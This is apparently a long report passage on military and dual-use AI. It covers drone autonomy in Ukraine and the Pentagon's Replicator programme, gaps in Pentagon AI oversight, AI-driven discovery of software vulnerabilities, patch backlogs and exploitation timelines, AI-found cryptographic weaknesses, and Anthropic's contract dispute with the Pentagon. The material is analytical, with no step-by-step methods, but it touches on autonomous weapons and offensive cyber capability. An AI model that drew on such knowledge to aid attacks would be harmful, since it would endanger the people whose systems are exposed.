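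Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy in interviews with Steckler. The initiative had no budget line of its own and relied on money from the Army, Navy and other services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers involved may have lacked technical expertise. One office then managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its munition.

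Better administration would not have made the drones autonomous, however. Autonomy is attractive because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the GPS signals it uses to navigate. A drone that finds its own way has to carry a computer, and small drones have little spare room or battery power. Steckler reports that the best software for detecting objects performs about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory. Models that can reason about a scene respond too slowly. Extra sensors help with navigation but add weight and use power. Large unmanned jets can carry this equipment, so they may become autonomous well before cheap quadcopters do.

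Training data is scarce as well. Waymo has recorded more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but no army has comparable data about its next battlefield. Even on the water, where there is less to see, unmanned ships are worse than people at spotting whales and dolphins. Enemies also try to look different from the examples in the training data. In one test, US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

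### What a $300 module can do

Ukraine has made progress by automating only part of a drone's flight. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. The pilot flies towards the target and selects it, and the drone can then continue on its own if it loses the radio link. The link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and comes close to enemy jammers.

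A 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. For example, if an AI navigation module raises a drone's price from $700 to $1,000 and the share that arrive from 15% to 75%, the cost per arrival falls from about $4,700 to about $1,300.

The comparison somewhat overstates the module's value, because a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and the report found that precision remained low. In this example, the module would be worth buying even if each drone that arrived did two-thirds less damage than before.

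Every unmanned system in Ukraine still has at least one pilot, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Swarms, in which drones coordinate, are at an early stage, and the head of The Fourth Law has called the state of the technology "overstated". The gain in Ukraine comes from adding modest autonomy to a very large number of cheap drones.

### Money and reorganisation

The difference between software and machines explains much of the disagreement between Sullivan and Steckler, but not all of it, because some software spreads slowly and some machines spread quickly. In 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed.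 American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

Adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains these exceptions better. Under this theory, the speed of adoption depends on how much money a new technology requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and reorganisation, so few navies adopted them. Even a cheap technology can spread slowly if it threatens existing units and careers.

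Applied to American military AI, the theory suggests the following pattern.

| Application | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil for office work | Little per user | Little | At least 1.7 million people have tried it |
| Maven | Moderate | Moderate, since existing staff do familiar work faster | More than 100,000 users, nine years after the program began |
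| LUCAS | $30 million contract | Little, since forces already fire long-range weapons | In combat in under a year |
| Cheap drones in every unit | Little per drone, but a lot for factories | A great deal, including new training, supply and control of airspace | Replicator delivered hundreds instead of thousands |

The Army's experience with the Shadow drone shows how reorganisation can fail even when money is available. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander told Steckler that this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later put Shadow drones in helicopter units, where crews treated them as an accessory. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the Apache could handle, and some units left it behind when they deployed.

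The Army nevertheless kept the programme for about a decade, until 2025. Steckler's squadron won an award as the best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the drones. The Army thus resisted a new way of fighting and then, after committing to a poor version of it, refused to give that version up.

People can use adoption-capacity theory to explain any outcome after the fact, by deciding that whatever spread slowly must have required more reorganisation. The theory is more useful as a forecast. It implies that the Pentagon will find it easy to give its staff better chatbots but much harder to let AI agents take over the work of a headquarters, because that changes who decides what.

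### What war can and cannot speed up

Peacetime rivalry has not been enough to remove these obstacles, but war removes some of them. Steckler considers how an all-out war between the United States and an equal opponent would affect each obstacle.

| Barrier | American example | Likely effect of all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Onboard computers limit small drones | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
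| Culture | Army aviators saw drones as accessories | Resistance at first, then change as losses mount |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices split responsibility for the Switchblade | Procedures become much faster |
| Politics | Congress has long blocked the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone | Opposition largely disappears |
| Industry | Drone makers need Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing components stay missing |
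| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew a year after its contract and entered service six years later | Tests get shorter, but troops still need equipment that works |
| Integration | The Army has no good way to manage airspace full of drones | Training and new routines still take months or years |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to strike | Approval gets faster, but people still give it |

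Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but has cut this to as little as two weeks. This is possible partly because most of its drones are cheap, so units can discard a design that fails. A soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that goes wrong. The same approach would be disastrous for a missile defence system, which a country buys in small numbers and which may have to work on the first day. Sullivan points out that Ukraine's soldiers and civilians bear the risk when foreign companies test unproven weapons at the front.

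Manufacturing responds more slowly. One drone maker told CNN that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", since American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons. Factory wages are also about ten times as high as in Ukraine. An emergency budget can cover those costs, but the factories to make batteries and motors would still have to be built. Ukraine has been trying to do without Chinese parts for years and has not fully succeeded.

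People also need time to learn. New pilots of Ukraine's small attack drones take about three months to become minimally effective. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighter jets, but the first arrived only in August 2024, and pilots needed several more months before they could fly them consistently. The F-16 had been in service for decades, so an unfamiliar autonomous system could well take longer.

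War therefore helps adoption most where the obstacle is a rule, a budget or someone's reluctance, and least where it is supply chains or skills, which a country has to build beforehand. This limits Sullivan's argument, because the pressure to act early is strongest once fighting starts, when it is too late to prepare much of what a force needs.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is trying to reorganise before the next war. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to have some of the powers of a military service, and Hegseth wants it to both buy and use equipment, so that operators and engineers can adapt drones together. The services are also creating careers for specialists in autonomous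 systems.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo under which officials plan to choose a commander by January 7, 2027, and start operating the command by October 1. They need legislation to fully establish it, but if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army has already ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

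The plan addresses two weaknesses of Replicator, which had no authority over the services and brought no new doctrine or units. But central control does not guarantee results. A single office has managed the F-35 fighter jet for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, yet the programme has had more than a decade of delays and its costs have grown by $250 billion. Separate components in each service could also recreate the divisions the command is supposed to end.

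### What is known about China

China's armed forces are harder to assess because most public evidence concerns what they plan to do or have bought. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a system designed to spread technology quickly. Chinese military writers call their goal "intelligentization", which they see as the stage after mechanisation and the spread of information technology. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state steers universities, laboratories and private companies towards military needs and makes it easier for them to win defence contracts.

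The most detailed evidence in that account comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month. State-owned companies and defence research institutes were at the centre of this market, but many newer suppliers also won contracts.

A contract notice shows that someone in the Chinese military ordered something, but not that the product worked, that combat units received it or that officers trusted it enough to use it. Replicator also placed orders, and a researcher who had seen only its contracts would have overestimated its results. But public notices probably leave out the most secret purchases, which may include some of China's most advanced systems.

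Equipment on display is only slightly better evidence. China paraded troops with robotic "wolves" in Beijing in September 2025, which proves that the machines exist but not that soldiers can fight with them. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. There are no Chinese equivalents of Maven's targeting figures or the success rates of Ukrainian drones, and even those wartime figures are uncertain.

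China's advantage in manufacturing is much better documented. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up more than 80% of the world market and 90% of the American commercial market. China could therefore probably build cheap drones in large numbers sooner than the United States. How well its forces could use them would depend on training, testing and honest reports from junior officers. Contracts and policy documents do not establish that China can spread AI through its forces at scale, although the Foreign Policy Research Institute presents China's system as proof that it can.

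The same scepticism applies to American plans. GenAI.mil, Maven and LUCAS are in use, but the 30-day rule, the pace-setting projects and the Autonomous Warfare Command are intentions.

### Who checks the Pentagon's AI

The Pentagon's AI oversight staff has not grown along with its ambitions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this oversight in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). As of February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, about a tenth of the number that Brookings counted across 41 civilian agencies. Such totals are a poor measure of scale, because a portal with more than a million users and a small experiment can each count as one use.

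The Pentagon calls its approach to safety and trustworthiness "Responsible AI". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) finding that the office in charge of this work had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the audit, the council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a set of tools for generative AI. Staff in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

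The Pentagon's AI chief is responsible for both speeding up AI adoption and overseeing AI safety. Since August 2025 the chief has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, the same official whom Hegseth told to set up the Barrier Removal Board. Independent testing has shrunk. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its operational testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%.

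GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten said none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output. Ten systems are too few to represent 378, but these gaps exist in more than one office.

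Such gaps can make adoption slower as well as more dangerous. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI was meant to speed up adoption by giving troops reasons to trust the systems. The captain who postponed the software update had no doctrine or training to rely on, and a 30-day deadline would not have provided either. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to define how the council works and how often it meets, and to address the staff shortage.

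## Cybersecurity, where one skill serves attack and defence

Armed forces need factories to turn better AI into more drones, but people who look for flaws in software can use a better model the day it is released. Cybersecurity, the protection of computers and data from intruders, matters in all three domains because shops, hospitals and armies often run the same operating systems, browsers and encryption. Anyone who finds a flaw in this software can help fix it or use it to break in.

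Paul Scharre, a vice president of CNAS who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he argued that logistics hold back physical war, while cyberwarfare happens in software and already moves at machine speed.

### Why new capability takes effect sooner

A model can read a program's code, run it and propose a repair without touching anything physical. METR's time horizons for this kind of work have doubled every few months. A model can also test within seconds whether a certain input makes a program misbehave, whereas researchers needed thousands of hospital records to discover how often Epic's sepsis predictor failed. Once a search tool works, its owner can run a thousand copies, paying only for the computing power.

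People need little permission to search for software flaws. Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone, including researchers and criminals, can examine its code without a licence, a clinical trial or a defence contract.

New models therefore had visible effects within weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it repaired in 2025.

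### From a flaw to an installed repair

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner has not allowed, such as reading private files. A researcher who finds one usually confirms that it is real and reports it privately to the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. They write, test and release a repair, called a patch. Most serious flaws also get a numbered public record, called a CVE, so that users know they need to update. Each user then has to install the patch.

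Attackers can exploit a software flaw that its maintainers don't yet know about, called a "zero-day". Once a patch is released, they can also study it to learn what flaw it fixes, then attack users who have not installed the patch.

| Step | What AI has sped up | What still takes people time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching large amounts of code | Little |
| Checking | Reproducing the fault | Judging whether it matters for security |
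| Report | Drafting the description | Reading it and replying |
| Repair | Writing a patch | Reviewing it and testing it with the rest of the program |
| Installation | Little so far | Testing the update on an organisation's own systems and finding a time to interrupt them |
| Exploitation | Probably the study of new patches | Choosing victims and making use of the access |

The discovery of vulnerabilities has sped up the most. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by November 13, 2026. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, and put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, some of the growth is because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers.

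Large companies have sped up repair as well. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the number of flaws discovered. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, it was fixing about 100 a month.

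These repairs create work for Microsoft's customers, whose security teams often have to test an update before installing it, in case it breaks other software. Those teams have not grown tenfold in a year to handle the extra work.

### Anthropic's unrepaired flaws

Small open-source projects have far fewer people than Microsoft to write patches. Their difficulties are easiest to see in the records of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the results, which gave these totals on November 2:

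| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six outside firms reproduce each flaw and judge its severity, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". To avoid this delay, the company has sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without the same independent check.

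VulnCheck counted fewer repairs than Anthropic did, using Anthropic's ledger, a public register of every flaw the company has reported or plans to report. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The two counts define a repair differently, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only those marked as fixed in the ledger. Maintainers have repaired about 4% of the reported flaws by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's.

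By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Between then and November 2, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the number reported but not patched tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the low number of fixes a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out, and the dashboard omits flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Patches also take time, so fixes always lag behind reports. But maintainers reasonably complain about the quality of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 from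 Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's own figures, since the outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. But they reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and they count a flaw as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because users can hardly ever reach the faulty code. A computer can quickly confirm that a program misbehaves, but someone who knows how people use the program has to decide whether an intruder could gain anything from the fault.

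KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, a much higher rate than Anthropic's, but 120 is few enough for a small team to check by hand.

### How fast a queue grows

A simple example with invented numbers shows why faster discovery can leave more flaws open. Suppose that a group of maintainers receives reports of 100 real flaws a month and repairs 100. AI then doubles the reports to 200 a month, while better coding tools raise repairs by a tenth, to 110. If λ is the number of reports a month, μ the number of repairs and B₀ the backlog at the start, the backlog after t months is

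B(t) = B₀ + (λ − μ)t

Starting from zero, the backlog grows by 90 a month and reaches 1,080 after a year. If the maintainers work through the reports in order, a flaw reported then waits almost ten months. If discovery doubled again in the second year and repair grew by another tenth, the backlog would reach 4,428 by the end of that year.

False reports make the backlog grow faster. Suppose the maintainers have 550 hours a month, enough for 110 repairs at five hours each, and dismissing a false report takes one hour. If 200 false reports arrive each month along with the 200 real ones, the maintainers have 350 hours left for repairs. They complete 70, and the backlog grows by 130 a month instead of 90.

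A long queue does harm mainly because maintainers can't tell in advance which flaws are dangerous. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. At that rate, they would exploit roughly three of the 200 real flaws in a month, and maintainers could easily repair those first if they knew which they were. The models' severity ratings are a poor guide. In an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

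The formula also assumes an endless supply of flaws. If old programs contain a limited number, discovery will eventually slow and maintainers can catch up, provided that new code does not add flaws as quickly.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

In July 2026, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them (Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them. When Microsoft released its 1,400 patches in October, it knew of attacks on only one of the flaws they fixed. Defenders also have some lasting advantages. A company can search its code before anyone else sees it, and one patch protects everybody who installs it.

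Researchers at Google see more danger in the period after a vendor releases a patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). The researchers attribute the rise more to the rapid use of flaws that vendors had already disclosed than to a surge in zero-days, and they think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches.

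One of Google's examples began with a success for defenders, when an AI agent made by the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software without human direction. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more by the seventh day. Defenders are much slower, typically taking three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities, according to Moody's research that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

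Both sides can cite the steady share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit. If that share was 1.4% in both years, the number exploited roughly doubled, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Zero Day Clock advises against calculating this share, because wider access to CVE numbers increases the number of recorded flaws without affecting the number exploited. The number exploited is a better guide to danger, and other lists also show it rising. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had gained 324 entries in 2026 by late November, compared with 224 in 2025. The lists differ widely in size because they have different rules for what to include.

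Counting the attack programs posted online would not resolve the dispute either. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that AI has increased the number of these posts, but many are fake and others contain no working code.

Measuring how soon attackers exploit a flaw and how soon users install its patch would be more informative. Suppose half of the computers still lacking a patch receive it every 30 days. After four days, when the first group attacked BeyondTrust's customers, 91% of computers would still be exposed. If half received it every three days, about 40% would be. Defenders are gaining if installation times fall faster than attack times.

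Researchers could also record how often attackers use reported flaws before they are repaired. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws if the flaws stayed in the queue long enough. More than a fifth of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger turned out to be duplicates, which suggests that the risk is real, since an attacker might also find a flaw that well-meaning researchers have found twice. A count of exploited flaws gives a bank robbery and a failed break-in the same weight, so the comparison also needs figures for money stolen and services interrupted.

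Until such data exist, the most plausible answer is that the gains depend on how quickly an organisation updates. A browser that updates itself benefits almost at once from AI that finds its flaws. A hospital that cannot easily switch off a machine to update it, or a warship whose captain distrusts a new software version, may be worse off, because attackers can study each published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Some users never update, and in the first week of September 2026, decoy computers that researchers use to observe attacks were still recording attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018.

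### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. No single maintainer can patch these weaknesses, because they affect every system that uses the flawed mathematics, whether it protects bank logins, phone calls or military networks.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Three US agencies had already announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive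 government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say these methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government the same day. One cryptographer called a warning of this kind from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes reporting that British officials had also confirmed the discovery by December 3. Within two days, a test of a commercial product had become a public matter of state security in two countries. It had been a private matter of state security for longer, since the companies made the discoveries "in recent months", but they are keeping the exact dates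 secret.

They are also withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. Researchers can usually publish the details of an ordinary flaw once a patch is out, which lets outsiders judge how serious it was. In this case, the agencies and the companies agree that there is no immediate widespread threat, but other organisations have to decide how urgently to act without knowing which cryptographic methods are weak. The NSA's guidance lists several common ones to remove, without stating that anyone has broken them. It suggests a larger version of RSA, one of the most widely used, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch.

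The companies argue that early discovery gives defenders time, and that other laboratories could find the same weaknesses. How much that time helps depends on how fast everyone else can switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to complete the move.

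Even an on-time switch to new encryption comes too late for data that has already been copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. If someone copies a patient's encrypted genetic record in 2028 and the hospital changes its encryption in 2030, the copy still has the old encryption.

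## How AI passes between civilian and military use, and what the law covers

AI companies passed the cryptography findings to the US government in a private warning. AI itself usually moves between civilian and military use in more ordinary ways, such as through a contract, a download or a change of job. The law often treats the two uses differently, so an unchanged model can become subject to different rules.

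### Routes into military use

An armed force can buy AI directly from its developer, as the Pentagon did in its 2025 contracts, or get it inside another company's product. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon had used Claude through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, and that defence contractors had built Claude into their products or used it to create them. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, points out that military AI also runs on commercial cloud services.

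Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so armed forces can use one without the supplier's cooperation. In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, including two from the armed forces' Academy of Military Science, described adapting an early version of Meta's Llama model for military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop people who already had the file. The ban probably restrained American defence agencies more than Chinese ones until November 2024, when Meta gave the American agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

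Civilian and military systems share hardware too. The same chips can train a chatbot or a program that recognises tanks, which is one reason the United States restricts chip exports to China. Cheap military drones contain motors, batteries and cameras from the civilian market, and Ukraine's forces rely on Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service.

People also carry knowledge from one sector to the other. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. Employees sometimes resist their company's military work. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. Google now supplies models for the Pentagon's AI portal.

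### Whether commercial AI reaches more armies

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) considers what would happen if companies kept leading AI development and armed forces needed much the same algorithms as civilians. Image recognition, for example, can label holiday photos or find objects in drone video. Under those conditions, military AI would reach more countries sooner because they could buy or copy it, and the first country to adopt it would have only a brief advantage. Stealth technology spread more slowly because its purpose was fundamentally military.

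Horowitz also wrote that the leaders would keep their advantage for longer if the most useful military AI came from defence research, or if computing became too expensive for all but the richest countries and companies.

Access has largely spread as in Horowitz's first scenario. For example, the Pentagon got a Google model on the day it was released, and Ukrainian drones carry cheap guidance modules. Bego says the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine have growing dual-use AI industries.

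But frontier models have become extremely expensive to build, as in the second scenario. The largest American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego, and the United States and China still have most of the world's AI research and computing power. Other countries can pay to use frontier models, but they can also lose access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that developers in India lost access to them overnight.

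An army that downloads an open-weight model avoids this danger but usually gets one some months behind the frontier. At the pace of progress METR measured for software, a model six months behind handles tasks only about 40% as long as those the leading model can handle. The leading model's advantage at any particular task therefore doesn't last long, but the leader stays ahead for as long as progress continues at that speed. The gap matters little for summarizing supply reports, but much more for finding flaws in an enemy's software before the enemy fixes them.

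Some military AI has no close civilian equivalent. For example, the best training data for software that recognises vehicles from a small drone is battlefield video, which armies can keep to themselves. Horowitz's first scenario therefore fits general-purpose software better than autonomous weapons. Armies with equal access to AI can also still differ in power, because they have to reorganise to use what they have bought.

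### Defence money in civilian technology

Defence money also goes to companies that serve civilians. By some estimates, venture-backed defence startups in America and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego puts all private investment in defence that year at more than $48 billion.

Bego expects some of this money to strengthen dual-use firms. For example, a company that develops AI targeting for drones might adapt it to monitor remote oil and gas installations. Government orders can also help a young firm grow large enough to compete, especially in a country with few private investors. Silicon Valley began with defence contracts, and Cold War military work contributed to semiconductors, GPS and the internet.

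Defence spending may influence civilian technology less today than it did during the Cold War, when armed forces were among the main buyers of advanced electronics. The $7.7 billion is less than 3% of what the largest technology companies spent on infrastructure in 2025. Defence money could transform the drone industry, or a small country's technology sector, without much effect on frontier models. It could also draw engineers away from civilian work. Bego describes the paper's conclusions as speculative, and the investment figures do not show how many products later reached civilian customers.

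Defence contracts can also make a company lose business abroad. Bego calls the growing ties between AI companies and their national governments "patriotic tech", and warns that these ties could increase distrust between countries and lead them to build separate technologies.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Countries can reduce distrust by inspecting each other's technology, as they have done with nuclear weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), in the journal International Organization, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how well inspections work. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is integration, meaning how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

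When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more detailed information to catch a country that cheats. If the technology is also deeply integrated, that information exposes unrelated military and commercial secrets, so an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating will probably reveal more than governments are willing to show.

| | Little integration | Deep integration |
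|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to distinguish** | Battleships, which five naval powers agreed to limit in 1922 | Combat aircraft, which look unlike airliners but come from the same industry |
| **Uses hard to distinguish** | Uranium enrichment, which can supply a reactor or a bomb but takes place at few sites | AI |

AI is difficult to inspect for two reasons. First, the same model, with the same parameters, can plan deliveries for a supermarket or supplies for an army, so inspectors would have to see what people ask it to do and which sensors or weapons they connect to it. Even Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to Claude. Second, businesses and hospitals use the same models and cloud services as armed forces, so inspectors with broad access could also see trade secrets and patients' records.

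Suppose that one in every 10,000 requests to a military model breaks an agreement. An inspector who reads n requests at random has this chance of finding at least one violation:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding an unlawful request, the inspector would have to read about 30,000 requests, nearly all of them lawful and many of them secret. Even then, the army could cheat by running a copy of the model somewhere else. Inspecting battleships was easier because the inspector only had to count and measure them.

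Hardware is easier to inspect than software. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and inspectors could count their chips. They would learn how much computing power a country has, but not how the country uses it. Inspectors could also count drones, but a later software update might let those drones choose their own targets.

### Anthropic's two limits

Without inspections, a supplier's contract is one of the few outside limits on how an army uses an AI model. Anthropic's contract terms led to a dispute that went to court in 2026.

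Claude was already well established in American national security work. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. The government version of Claude had looser terms than the commercial product, and staff could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

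In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy many separate records about a person and use AI to combine them into a detailed account of that person's life.

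Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to other suppliers.

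American forces attacked Iran the next day and reportedly used Claude in the campaign. They were still using it in April, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The military confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools" and said people made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon can hardly have expected imminent sabotage if it kept relying on Claude in combat, although the six-month transition permitted this use and removing software during a war would also have been dangerous.

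### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company when they needed an exception to its limits. An army under attack might not have time to call. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

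In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it provides an essential system but reserves control over lawful uses.

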